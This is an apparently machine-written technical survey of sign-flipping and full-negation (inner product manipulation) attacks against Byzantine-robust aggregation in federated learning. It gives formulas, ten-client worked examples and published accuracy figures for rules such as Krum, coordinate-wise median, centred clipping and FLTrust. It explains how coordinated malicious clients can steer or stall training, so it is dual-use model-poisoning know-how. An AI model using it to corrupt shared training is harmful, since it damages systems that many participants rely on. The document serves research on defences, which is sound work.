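# Sign-flipping, label-flipping, mimicry and full-negation attacks in tests of Byzantine-robust training

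## Shared training, malicious clients and robust aggregation

Byzantine-robust training is distributed machine learning designed to tolerate participants who send harmful contributions to the shared model. The usual setting is federated learning, which *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) proposed as a way to train on the private data held by phones and similar devices. Each device computes an update to the shared model from its own data and sends only the update to a central server, which combines the updates. Since the server never sees the data, it has no simple way to check that an update was computed honestly.

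A participant in shared training is called a client (many papers say "worker"). Researchers call a client Byzantine, or malicious, when it may send anything at all, whether through a hardware fault, corrupted data or intent. The term "Byzantine" goes back to a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease about generals who must agree on a plan while some of them are traitors. The standard defence is to replace plain averaging with a robust aggregator, a rule for combining updates that limits the damage. Nobody can try every harmful update, so researchers test these rules by simulating a few known attacks: sign-flipping, label-flipping, mimicry and full negation, often with a fifth, "A Little Is Enough" (ALIE). There is no official list, and papers differ on which attacks to include, how to define them and how strong to make them.

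### One round of training

The server holds the model's parameters $\theta$, a long vector of adjustable numbers, and starts each round by sending $\theta$ to all $n$ clients. Each honest client takes a small random batch of its own data and computes the gradient, the direction in which the model's error on that batch rises fastest. It sends this vector back as its update $x_i$. The server combines the $n$ updates into one vector $R$ and takes a small step against it, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta R$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. In federated averaging, the method of McMahan and colleagues, each client takes several training steps before reporting, so the server receives changed weights instead of a single gradient. This report uses "update" for both.

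The usual assumptions about the attacker are pessimistic. The server is reliable, but the malicious clients know the aggregation rule, see the honest updates before choosing their own, and cooperate. The malicious fraction of clients, $\delta$, must be below one half, because no algorithm can guarantee anything once there are as many malicious clients as honest ones. The set of malicious clients must also stay fixed. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, point out that convergence is impossible if a different group can turn malicious in every round. Some attacks need far less power. Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019), in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, distinguish clients that send arbitrary updates from clients that train on altered data but otherwise follow the procedure.

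### Why a plain average fails

The plain average of the updates is

$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{n}\,(x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_n).$$

Suppose client $n$ is malicious and wants the average to equal some vector $U$ of its choosing. It sends

$$x_n = nU - (x_1 + \dots + x_{n-1}).$$

If a server averages the updates from $n$ clients, one malicious client that knows the others' updates can make the average equal any vector $U$ by sending $nU$ minus the sum of those updates. For example, if three honest clients send 1, 2 and 3, a fourth can make the average −5 by sending −26. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, 2017) proved the same for every weighted sum in which no client has weight zero, so reweighting the clients does not help unless the server already knows whom to exclude.

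Discarding values as odd as −26 is not enough. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, observe that a few clients sending moderate values, which are hard to detect, can still cause a significant loss. Malicious clients can also defeat simple defences by cooperating. Blanchard and colleagues show that if the server selects the single update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, it can withstand one malicious client but not two. One sends a vector so remote that it moves the mean of all the updates away from the honest ones. The other sends a vector at the new mean, which then has the smallest total distance, so the server selects it.

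### The aggregation rules

Krum, the rule Blanchard and colleagues proposed, keeps the idea of selecting a central update but ignores remote ones. For each update, the server finds the $n-f-2$ others nearest to it, where $f$ is the number of malicious clients it prepares for, and adds up the squared distances. It then uses the update with the lowest sum, while a variant called Multi-Krum averages several of the lowest-scoring updates. The original rule requires $n > 2f+2$. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) adapts it slightly, discarding $f$ distant vectors instead of $f+1$, and this version works whenever fewer than half the clients are malicious. Papers that report results for "Krum" may therefore use slightly different rules.

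Yin and colleagues analysed two rules that treat each coordinate of the vector separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value in each coordinate. The trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the largest and smallest values and averages the rest, so whoever runs the server has to guess that share in advance.

The geometric median does not require such a guess. It is the point with the smallest total distance (not squared) to all the updates, and it stays robust as long as the corrupted updates carry less than half the total weight. Pillutla and colleagues based their method, RFA, on it, partly because a server can approximate the geometric median through a few rounds of secure averaging, a cryptographic procedure that reveals averages but not individual clients' vectors.

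Centred clipping, from Karimireddy and colleagues, works differently. The server starts from a reference point $v$, normally the previous round's aggregate, and limits how far any client can pull away from it:

$$v_{\text{new}} = v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - v)\,\min\!\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert x_i - v\rVert}\right).$$

An update within distance $\tau$ of $v$ counts in full. If an update is farther away, the rule keeps its direction from $v$ but shortens its distance to $\tau$, so no client can move the result by more than $\tau/n$. Someone has to choose $\tau$. The proof covers malicious fractions only up to 0.1, while the experiments in the same paper use 5 malicious clients out of 25 for most attacks and 11 for one.

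All these rules are meant to approximate the honest mean, the average of the honest clients' updates. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) defines a rule as robust if its expected squared distance from the honest mean is at most $c\,\delta\rho^2$, where $c$ is a constant, $\delta$ is the fraction of clients that are malicious, and $\rho^2$ bounds the expected squared distance between two honest updates. The permitted error is zero when no client is malicious or when all honest updates are identical, and it grows with the malicious fraction and the spread of the honest updates. Most of the attacks exploit that spread.

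### Worker momentum

An aggregation rule may limit the damage in any single round and still let the model drift off course over thousands of rounds. Gradients from small batches are noisy, so a malicious client can hide a small push in the noise and repeat it every round. In *Learning from History*, Karimireddy and colleagues proved that any rule without memory of past rounds leaves some error on certain training problems, however long training runs. Krum, the trimmed mean and both medians have no such memory.

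Their remedy is worker momentum. Each client keeps a running average of its gradients $g_i$,

$$m_i \leftarrow (1-\beta)\,g_i + \beta\, m_i,$$

and sends $m_i$ in place of the raw gradient. With $\beta = 0.9$, a common setting, the average reaches back over roughly ten batches. Random noise largely cancels over that span, but a push that always points the same way does not, so it stands out more. What momentum cannot cancel is a lasting difference between clients' data.

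### Heterogeneity and the Dirichlet split

Such differences are called heterogeneity, or non-IID data. One person photographs dogs and another photographs food, so their honest updates point in different directions. Heterogeneity makes malicious updates harder to detect, and it also makes the aggregation rules themselves less accurate. If 51 honest clients send +1 and 50 send −1, the honest mean is about 0.01, yet Krum and the median both return 1. Karimireddy and colleagues showed this effect on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with 20 honest clients, no attackers, and some digits much rarer than others. When the clients' data also differed, plain averaging reached 98.75% accuracy, Krum 89.90%, the geometric median 82.60% and the coordinate-wise median 80.36%. The models trained with the three robust rules had in effect learned only the two or three most common digits. Centred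 clipping, which discards no client's update, reached 98.78%.

Researchers control heterogeneity in experiments by dividing an ordinary labelled dataset unevenly among clients. They usually follow the method of Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*. For each client, they draw a set of class proportions from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random ways of dividing a whole into shares, and then fill the client's dataset in those proportions. The Dirichlet parameter $\alpha$ controls how skewed the split is. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, every client gets the same mixture of classes, and as it approaches zero, each client holds a single class. Hsu and colleagues divided CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, among 100 clients with 500 images each. In the most skewed settings,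 ordinary federated averaging reached only 30.1% accuracy with no malicious client involved (momentum applied at the server raised this to 76.9%). Accuracy under attack is therefore hard to interpret without the attack-free accuracy on the same split.

Values of $\alpha$ are not directly comparable across all papers. Hsu and colleagues multiply $\alpha$ by the overall class proportions, which are one tenth each for ten balanced classes. *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) uses the other common formula, which gives every class the full $\alpha$. With ten balanced classes, an $\alpha$ of 1 in Hsu and colleagues' formula produces the same skew as 0.1 in the other. Papers also describe the same value differently. *Rethinking LoRA* treats 0.5 as severe heterogeneity, while *The Vital Role of Gradient Clipping in Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Learning* (Allouah,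 Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) treats it as low heterogeneity.

### Mixing updates before aggregation

Bucketing is one of two preliminary steps that make honest updates more alike before the server applies one of the rules above. The server shuffles the updates, groups them into buckets of size $s$, averages each bucket and aggregates the averages. Karimireddy and colleagues show that this divides the variance between honest inputs by $s$, but it can multiply the malicious share by $s$, since one bad update corrupts the average of its whole bucket. In their attack-free MNIST test, buckets of two raised the accuracy of the coordinate-wise median from 80.36% to 95.59%.

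Nearest-neighbour mixing, described in *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023), replaces each update with the average of the $n-f$ updates closest to it, itself included, and then aggregates the results. It does not depend on how updates are randomly assigned to buckets, but the server has to compare every pair of updates. A malicious update can still enter these averages if it lies close enough to the honest ones.

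### What a simulated test reports

In a typical test, one program simulates the server and all the clients. It splits the dataset among the clients, makes some of them malicious, trains the model under one attack, and reports test accuracy, the share of unseen examples that the model classifies correctly. It then repeats this for each of the other attacks. Some papers fix the total number of clients and others fix the number of honest ones, which changes the malicious fraction. For example, three malicious clients make up 30% of a fixed total of ten, but 23% if they are added to ten honest clients.

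*ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025), a software library for such tests, summarises results by their worst case. It takes the highest accuracy the model reaches at any point under each attack and reports the lowest of these values. Allouah and colleagues used the same measure in *Fixing by Mixing*, on MNIST with 4 malicious clients among 17 and $\alpha = 0.1$. Without malicious clients the model reached 98.03%. Krum's worst case was 10.19%, about what guessing among ten digits would give, and nearest-neighbour mixing raised it to 70.07%. Because the measure uses each run's peak accuracy, it overstates the performance of a defence under which the model improves early and collapses later.

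### A worked example with ten clients

The attacks are easiest to compare on numbers small enough to check by hand. Take ten clients, three of them malicious, so that $\delta = 0.3$, and let each update be a single number. The seven honest clients send one of two sets:

- Honest set A: 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6
- Honest set B: −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4

Both sets have a mean and median of 1.0. Set B, which represents heterogeneous clients, spreads set A's values five times as far from 1.0, raising the standard deviation from 0.4 to 2.0. Ideally, the server's aggregate would be 1.0. A smaller positive result slows training, zero stops it, and a negative result moves the model the wrong way. Two honest clients in set B send negative updates, so a negative update does not prove that a client is malicious.

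With three malicious values added, the server has ten numbers to combine:

| Rule | What the server does with the ten numbers |
|---|---|
| Plain average | Adds them and divides by ten |
| Krum | For each number, sums the squared distances to its five nearest others; returns the number with the lowest sum |
| Coordinate-wise median | Returns the midpoint of the fifth and sixth in order |
| Trimmed mean | Drops the three lowest and three highest; averages the other four |
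| Geometric median | Same as the median, for single numbers |
| Centred clipping | Starts from $v$ and lets each number move the result by at most $\tau/10$ |
| Nearest-neighbour mixing | Replaces each number with the average of itself and its six nearest others, then applies a rule above |
| Bucketing in pairs | Averages five random pairs, then applies a rule above |

Bucketing does not suit this example, because three malicious clients can land in three different pairs and corrupt three of the five inputs. No rule in the table can withstand a corrupted majority.

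## Sign-flipping attacks

A sign-flipping client behaves like an honest one until it reports. It computes its true update $x_i$ from its own data, multiplies it by a negative constant and sends

$$-s\,x_i,$$

where $s$ is the attack strength. Since the server steps against whatever it receives, the flipped update pushes the model towards more error on that client's data.

The attacker does not need to know anything about the other clients' updates or the aggregation rule, and can run the attack from a single compromised device. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, argue that attacks built from honest clients' updates are impractical, because the malicious client has to wait for the slowest participant and may then fail to upload in time. Sign-flipping avoids this delay. It can also happen by accident, since a hardware fault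 can reverse the sign of a number.

### Published definitions

Papers mostly agree on the idea but use different multipliers $s$. *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses the plain negative, $s = 1$, and *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* follows it. *RSA* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2018) sets $s = 4$, and *Byzantine-Robust Variance-Reduced Federated Learning over Distributed Non-i.i.d. Data* (2020) sets $s = 5$. *Zeno++* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) uses $s = 10$ and credits the attack to a 2018 paper by Damaskinos and colleagues.

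The vector the attacker flips also varies. In the RSA method, clients send their model parameters instead of gradients, so a malicious client sends a whole model multiplied by −4. In *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication* (2026), the attacker negates the compressed message it would otherwise have sent.

When clients train for several steps before reporting, an attacker can flip the sign of either the total update or the gradient at each step. In *FedReason* (Mohammadi Ruzbahani, Yazdinejad and Karimipour, 2026), the malicious client trains normally, then reverses its total update and multiplies it by three. In *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (Li, Ngai and Voigt, 2023), the malicious client flips the gradient at every local step, so each step moves toward higher loss.

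Reversing every local step can produce a very different update from reversing the total change. Suppose the error is $\theta^2/2$, the model starts at $\theta = 1$ and the learning rate is 0.1. Fifty honest steps shrink $\theta$ to about 0.005, a change of −0.995. An attacker who reverses the total change sends +0.995. An attacker who reverses every step multiplies $\theta$ by 1.1 each time, reaches about 117 and sends about +116, without applying a large multiplier. Real networks do not follow this formula, but similar growth would explain a result from Li, Ngai and Voigt. They trained on CIFAR-10 with 5 malicious clients among 20 and the same mixture of classes on every client. Under plain averaging, the model reached 57.62% accuracy when each client sent one gradient per round and the malicious clients flipped theirs. When clients took 50 local steps per round, it reached 10.00%, no better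 than guessing. The coordinate-wise median, which does not depend on how far out an extreme value lies, reached 73.86% in the 50-step setting.

Many papers call the attack "bit flipping". Karimireddy and colleagues use that name for the plain negative in their bucketing experiments and give hardware failure as a cause. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under $(L_0, L_1)$-Smoothness* (2026) lists it as "Bit/Sign Flipping". The name makes sense because a computer stores the sign of a number in a single bit. *Zeno* (2018) simulates flipping that bit, then copies one faulty gradient over the other faulty ones, so every faulty client sends the same vector.

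Two older papers use the names for different attacks, so readers need to check the formula to know which attack a paper ran. The "bit-flip attack" in *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018) flips the 22nd, 30th, 31st and 32nd bits of individual numbers, which can change their size as well as their sign. In *Federated Variance-Reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent with Robustness to Byzantine Attacks* (2019), "sign-flipping" clients all send −3 times the honest mean, which is full negation.

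### The effect on the aggregate

Suppose the malicious clients' true updates have the same average $\mu$ as the honest ones. The plain average of all the updates is then

$$(1-\delta)\mu - \delta s\mu = \bigl[1 - \delta(1+s)\bigr]\mu.$$

At $s = 1$ the factor is $1 - 2\delta$, which stays positive as long as fewer than half the clients are malicious. Plain flips therefore slow training under simple averaging but do not reverse it. This explains why simple averaging performed well with 8 faulty clients, a result that *Zeno* reports as surprising.

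The average turns negative once $s$ exceeds $(1-\delta)/\delta$, or about 2.3 when 30% of clients are malicious. Most of the papers above use the plain negative, which is below this threshold, while the others use strengths of 3 to 10, which are above it. Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on MNIST with 20 clients, of which 4 or 8 were malicious. With 4 attackers at $s = 4$, the factor is exactly zero, so the flipped updates cancel the honest ones on average. With 8 attackers at the same strength, it is −1, so the model takes full-size steps in the wrong direction. Plain averaging failed in both cases. The geometric median, the coordinate-wise median and the RSA method all still worked, though the coordinate-wise median did slightly worse than the other two.

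If the three malicious clients' true updates in the ten-client example all equal 1.0, they send −1 at strength 1 and −4 at strength 4. The ideal aggregate is still 1.0.

| Rule | Set A, strength 1 | Set A, strength 4 | Set B, strength 1 | Set B, strength 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.4 | −0.5 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.25 | −0.5 |
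| Krum | 0.8, 1.0 or 1.2 (tied) | 0.8, 1.0 or 1.2 (tied) | −1 | 0, 1 or 2 (tied) |

The spread of the honest updates does not affect the plain average, which depends only on their total. It does affect the median, but the strength of the attack does not, because three extra values at the low end shift the middle of the list by the same number of places whether they are −1 or −4. In set A, the neighbouring honest values are all close to 1.0, so the shift changes the median little. In set B, the same shift takes the median below zero, so at strength 1 the median moves the model the wrong way while the plain average still moves it the right way.

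Krum performs worst in set B at the lower strength. One honest client in set B also sends −1, so its value forms a tight group of four with the three malicious ones, and Krum returns −1. At strength 4 the malicious values are far from the others, and Krum does not select them. A stronger flip therefore does more damage to the average but less to Krum. The example somewhat overstates the attack, because real sign-flipping clients have different data and do not send identical vectors.

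### What gives the attack away

A server can check an update's length (norm) and its direction. Multiplying an update by $-s$ makes it $s$ times as long, so an enlarged flip ($s > 1$) stands out by its norm. A plain flip ($s = 1$) leaves the norm unchanged, so any defence that checks only for oversized updates will let it through.

A sign-flipped update is easier to detect by its direction. The usual measure is the cosine similarity between two updates, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Flipping one update reverses the sign of the cosine, but flipping both leaves it unchanged, so sign-flipping clients are as similar to each other as honest clients are.

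A sign-flipped update stands out more in a single round when the honest updates agree closely. For two honest updates $x$ and $y$, the squared distance is $\lVert x\rVert^2 + \lVert y\rVert^2 - 2\,x\cdot y$. If one of the two clients flips its update, the last term becomes $+2\,x\cdot y$. When both updates have length 1 and their cosine is 0.9, the squared distance rises from 0.2 to 3.8. When their cosine is 0.05, as can happen with small batches or very different data, it rises only from 1.9 to 2.1. Krum and the geometric median rely on distances, so in that case they can barely distinguish the flipped update from an honest one.

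The choice of reference for the cosine also matters. In *FedReason*, a large language model on the server inspects the clients' updates and writes the aggregation rule as a short program. With 3 of 10 clients flipping at strength 3, it found in the first round that three updates were about three times the median length, resembled each other, and had a cosine of about −0.2 with the mean of the other seven. Comparing each client with the average of all the others had wrongly flagged all seven honest clients, because the three flipped updates, at triple length, outweighed the six other honest ones and reversed the average's direction. The language model switched to the median of each client's pairwise cosines, which three clients out of ten cannot control.

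Defences can also check a gradient's direction by counting its positive and negative entries, but a plain sign flip can evade this check. If an honest gradient has about as many positive entries as negative ones, reversing every sign barely changes the counts. *Byzantine-robust Federated Learning through Collaborative Malicious Gradient Filtering* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) reports this problem with SignGuard, a defence that groups clients by their sign counts. On CIFAR-10, SignGuard accepted 39% of the flipped updates and rejected 31% of the honest ones. Adding cosine similarity to the grouping cut the share of flipped updates it accepted to 10%.

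### The 2020 experiment and the use of history

Allen-Zhu and colleagues tested the plain flip on ten clients, four of them malicious. They trained ResNet-20, a small image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10 for 140 passes over the data, without momentum and with batches of ten images per client. They ran each defence at three learning rates and kept its best accuracy. Training on the honest gradients alone gave 91.7% accuracy.

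| Method | Accuracy under the plain flip |
|---|---|
| Plain average | 81.4% |
| Geometric median | 59.65% |
| Krum | 57.03% |
| Zeno | 22.4% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 22% |
| SafeguardSGD (two windows) | 92.08% |

Every older defence did worse than no defence. Four malicious clients out of ten is one more than Krum's original conditions allow, but even with three, Krum reached only 70.87%. The batches of ten images are probably the main reason for these poor results. Gradients from such small batches are noisy and have little in common, so a rule based on distances chooses almost at random. Both Krum and this version of the geometric median return a single client's gradient, and a random choice has the correct sign six times in ten. On average, this moves the model in the right direction as weakly as the plain average does, but with about three times the noise. Zeno scores each update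 on data held by the server, but it used only ten images, too few to tell whether a gradient's sign was reversed.

In SafeguardSGD, which Allen-Zhu and colleagues proposed, the server adds up each client's gradients over a long window and compares the sums. As with worker momentum, noise partly cancels but a constant bias does not. After $t$ rounds, the honest clients' sums differ from one another by an amount proportional to $\sqrt{t}$, while a flipping client's sum differs from theirs by an amount proportional to $t$, so the bias eventually exceeds the noise however noisy the gradients are. The server removed all four attackers within 150 rounds, less than a third of the first pass over the data. By then, honest clients' sums were at most 6.9 from the reference client's, while a malicious client's could be more than 11 away.

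The method requires the server to know which client sent each update, but Xu and colleagues assume anonymous updates to protect privacy, and Xie and colleagues point out that malicious clients can fake their identities.

### Later defences

The 2020 figures are outdated. They describe rules with no worker momentum and no check on direction, working from extremely noisy gradients. A year later, Xu and colleagues tested the same plain flip with momentum and a larger network, on 50 clients with 10 malicious. Plain averaging reached 79.63%, SignGuard 88.61%, and SignGuard with cosine similarity 92.48%, compared with 93.16% with no attack. Multi-Krum, which averages several updates instead of returning one, reached 92.36% when given the number of attackers. The smaller malicious fraction also helped, so momentum does not explain all of the improvement.

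Other defences give the server a small clean dataset and check each update against it. Zeno++, by Xie and colleagues, does this for asynchronous training, in which the server applies each update as soon as it arrives and has no others to compare it with. If accepted, a single update flipped at strength 10 undoes about ten honest steps. Zeno++ rescales each update to the length of a gradient computed on the server's own data and accepts it only if the two point in sufficiently similar directions. With 4 malicious clients out of 10, it trained slightly more slowly than attack-free training, and with 8 it still made reasonable progress, though it rejected about half of the honest updates. An earlier defence, Kardam, rejected every malicious update in these tests, but it also rejected nearly 99% of the honest ones and learned less than a server training alone on its 2,500 validation images.

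FLTrust trains its own update on the server's data, gives every client's update the same length, and weights each by its cosine with the server's update, counting negative values as zero. A flipped update that opposes the server's therefore gets no weight, however much the attacker enlarges it. Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues compared it with older rules on CIFAR-10 at $\alpha = 0.5$, with 3 of 10 clients flipping at strength 3:

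| Method | No attack | Sign-flipping |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 87.34% | 10.00% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 84.94% | 57.17% |
| Trimmed mean | 86.07% | 51.44% |
| Krum | 52.95% | 51.82% |
| FLTrust | 87.81% | 85.95% |
| FedReason | 87.77% | 85.24% |

The results under attack come from only two runs per method, so the gap between FLTrust and FedReason means little. Both methods rely on 500 clean labelled images held by the server, which many deployments may not have. Krum gave the attackers no weight, and its accuracy was almost as low when nobody attacked. Its losses came from relying on one client's update when the clients' data differed. The median, by contrast, lost nearly 28 points to the attack.

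## Full-negation attacks

In a full-negation attack, every malicious client sends the same vector, a negative multiple of the honest mean:

$$-\varepsilon\,\bar g, \qquad \bar g = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{i\ \text{honest}} x_i .$$

Here $H$ is the number of honest clients and $\varepsilon > 0$ is the attack strength. A sign-flipping client negates its own update without needing anything from other clients, so *ByGARS* (2020) classes sign-flipping as a local attack. Full negation requires the attackers to coordinate and to know or estimate the honest mean.

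Papers usually give the attackers knowledge of the honest updates. *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication* assumes an attacker who knows the data of all clients. In *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik, 2026), the malicious clients have no data and build their vector from the honest clients' momentum. This is easy in a simulation, where one program holds every update. Real attackers could instead estimate the honest average by computing honest updates on their own data and averaging them. If their data resemble everyone else's, the average of $M$ such updates has $\sqrt{M}$ times less noise than a single one. If their data differ, the estimate is biased and the attack becomes closer to a coordinated sign flip.

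### Names and formulas

"Full negation" is a descriptive term, and papers that run the attack use other names for it. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019) called it inner product manipulation (IPM) in *Fall of Empires*. Other papers name it after that title, as "Fall of Empires", "FOE" or "empire". For instance, *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* (2025) runs FOE as one of five attacks, separate from sign-flipping.

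Papers also write the attack vector in two ways. Xie and colleagues use $-\varepsilon\bar g$. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* uses $(1-\zeta)\bar g$, which is the same vector when $\zeta = 1+\varepsilon$. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) uses $\zeta = 1.1$ and notes that this corresponds to $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

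The formula for this attack varies between papers and can't be inferred from the name. *Fault Tolerant ML* (2024) calls the attack "Empire" and uses $-\varepsilon\bar g$, with $\varepsilon = 0.5$. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) calls it IPM, uses $(1-\tau)\bar g$, and searches for the most damaging $\tau$. Confusing the two conventions is a serious mistake, because a strength of 0.5 gives $-0.5\bar g$ in the first and $0.5\bar g$ in the second, which reverses the gradient only when $\tau > 1$.

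Several papers call the same construction "sign-flipping". *MANDERA* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) defines sign-flipping as $-r$ times the honest mean. Malinovsky and colleagues use "sign-flip" for $-\bar g$ and "IPM" for $-0.1\bar g$, so two columns of their results show the same attack at different strengths.

### The effect on the plain average

With $H$ honest and $M$ malicious clients, the honest updates sum to $H\bar g$ and the malicious ones to $-\varepsilon M\bar g$. The plain average is therefore

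$$\frac{H\bar g - \varepsilon M \bar g}{H+M} = \frac{H-\varepsilon M}{H+M}\,\bar g .$$

The factor has the same form as the one for sign-flipping, which holds only when the malicious clients' true updates average to the honest mean. For full negation, the factor is exact in every round, whatever the clients' data, so the average is always a scalar multiple of the honest mean.

The factor is zero at $\varepsilon = H/M$. Zhu and colleagues call this special case the zero-gradient attack, in which the updates cancel and the model stops moving. With 3 malicious clients among 10, the required strength is 7/3, and with 5 among 25 it is 4. The model still learns below that strength, though in shorter steps, while above it every step increases the error.

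An attacker can also choose what it sends so that the poisoned average points directly opposite the clean one. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (2024) calls this attack gradient ascent and credits it to Blanchard and colleagues. Solving the formula above for an average of $-\lambda\bar g$ gives $\varepsilon = (H + \lambda(H+M))/M$. For a full-size backward step ($\lambda = 1$), three attackers among ten need a strength of about 5.7, and a single attacker among ten needs 19.

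### The ten-client example

In the worked example the honest mean is 1.0 for both sets, so the three malicious clients send −0.1 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and about −2.33 at $\varepsilon = 7/3$. (The earlier sign-flipping figures are also full negation, at strengths 1 and 4, because the example assumed that every malicious client's true update was exactly 1.0.)

| Rule | Set A, ε = 0.1 | Set B, ε = 0.1 | Set A, ε = 7/3 | Set B, ε = 7/3 |
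|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0.7 | −0.05 | 0.7 | −0.5 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.7 | −0.5 |
| Krum | 0.8, 1.0 or 1.2 (tied) | −0.1 or 0 (tied) | 0.8, 1.0 or 1.2 (tied) | −2 |

At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the undefended average loses a third of its step in both sets. The median does slightly better than the average in set A but worse in set B. The fifth and sixth numbers in order in set B are −0.1 and 0, so even this weak attack makes the median −0.05 and moves the model slightly backwards.

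The −2 in the last column comes from an honest client. It is the honest value furthest below the mean, but it has the lowest Krum score of all ten because three malicious values at −2.33 lie close to it. Krum therefore selected it, which excluded every malicious update, but the step was still twice the normal size and in the wrong direction.

### Distance from the honest mean and direction of the step

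Xie and colleagues built their paper around this kind of failure. The guarantees for robust rules at the time limited the distance between the aggregate $R$ and the honest mean. But gradient descent needs $R$ to point broadly the same way as the true gradient, so that the angle between them is at most a right angle and their inner product is not negative.

The two requirements come apart when the honest mean is short. If $R$ lies within distance $r$ of $\bar g$, then

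$$\langle R, \bar g\rangle \;\ge\; \lVert\bar g\rVert\,\bigl(\lVert\bar g\rVert - r\bigr).$$

Closeness ensures a correct direction only when $r$ is smaller than the length of $\bar g$.

Under the definition of robustness from Karimireddy and colleagues, the squared error may reach $c\,\delta\rho^2$, where $\rho^2$ measures the spread of the honest updates as the average squared distance between two honest clients. In the example, $\rho^2$ is 0.37 in set A and 9.33 in set B. With $\delta = 0.3$ and $c = 1$, the rule's output may therefore differ from the honest mean of 1.0 by up to 0.33 in set A and 1.67 in set B. The output must then be positive in set A, but it can be as low as −0.67 in set B, so the median's −0.05 there is well within this bound.

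The problem gets worse as training goes on. The true gradient shrinks towards zero as the model approaches a minimum, but the noise from small batches remains, so the permitted error eventually exceeds the length of the gradient. Xie and colleagues said that the earlier proofs were correct. Krum's convergence proof, for example, requires the gradient to be large compared with the noise, which is no longer true near a minimum.

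One proposed criterion counts an aggregation rule as tolerant only if the expected inner product between its output and the true gradient is at least zero. A rule that always returned zero would meet this criterion, though the model would never learn anything, so the criterion can disqualify a defence but cannot show that one works. It also covers only a single round. A reversed step near a minimum moves the model to a place where the gradient is larger, and there the same rule may point the right way again. The attack then leaves the model hovering some distance from the minimum instead of driving it away altogether.

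### How the median fails

Xie and colleagues analyzed the coordinate-wise median with the largest possible minority of malicious clients, such as 12 of 25. All the honest clients draw from the same data, so the attack does not depend on heterogeneity. In a coordinate where the true gradient is positive, the attackers can place their 12 values below all 13 honest ones. The median is the thirteenth value in order, so it is then the smallest honest value. Xie and colleagues proved that the expected median has the wrong sign whenever the true gradient is smaller than $\sigma/\sqrt{12}$, or about 0.29σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the honest values. This bound holds for any distribution. If the noise is normally distributed, the smallest of 13 values lies on average 1.67σ below the mean, so the expected median has the wrong sign for any gradient smaller than that.

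The attack also works if one or more of the 13 honest values fall below $-\varepsilon\bar g$ in that coordinate, because the thirteenth value in order is then malicious and the median is exactly $-\varepsilon\bar g$. In this case, raising $\varepsilon$ makes the backward step larger until the malicious values pass the lowest honest value, after which raising it further changes nothing.

The median is much more robust when there are fewer attackers. If 5 of 25 clients are malicious and send very low values, the median is the eighth smallest of the 20 honest values, about 0.3σ below the mean for normal noise. The attack can still reverse the sign of coordinates with small gradients, but 12 attackers can do so for gradients more than five times as large.

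### How Krum fails

Krum scores each update by adding up its distances to its nearest neighbours. With 11 malicious clients among 25, it counts 12 neighbours. The malicious updates are identical, so each has 10 neighbours at distance zero and only two honest neighbours that add to its score, while all 12 distances are positive for an honest update.

Xie and colleagues proved that Krum selects the malicious vector if there are more than $2(\varepsilon+2)^2/\varepsilon^2 + 2$ honest clients, no honest update is further from the honest mean $\bar g$ than the length of $\bar g$, and $\varepsilon\bar g$ is no longer than the smallest gap between two honest updates. They point out that these conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and the theorem is too strict to explain small attacks. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ it requires more than 884 honest clients, while their own experiment had 14. In their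 nine-client example, six honest clients send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, three malicious ones send −0.1, and Krum returns −0.1 although no honest client sent a negative number.

A rough calculation covers the realistic case. Suppose the honest mean has length $G$ and each honest update adds independent noise of length $s$. In a model with many parameters, the noise vectors are nearly at right angles, so two honest updates are about $2s^2$ apart in squared distance, and a malicious update is about $s^2 + (1+\varepsilon)^2G^2$ from an honest one. Comparing the scores for 11 malicious clients among 25, Krum selects the malicious vector as long as

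$$\varepsilon < 3.3\,\frac{s}{G} - 1 .$$

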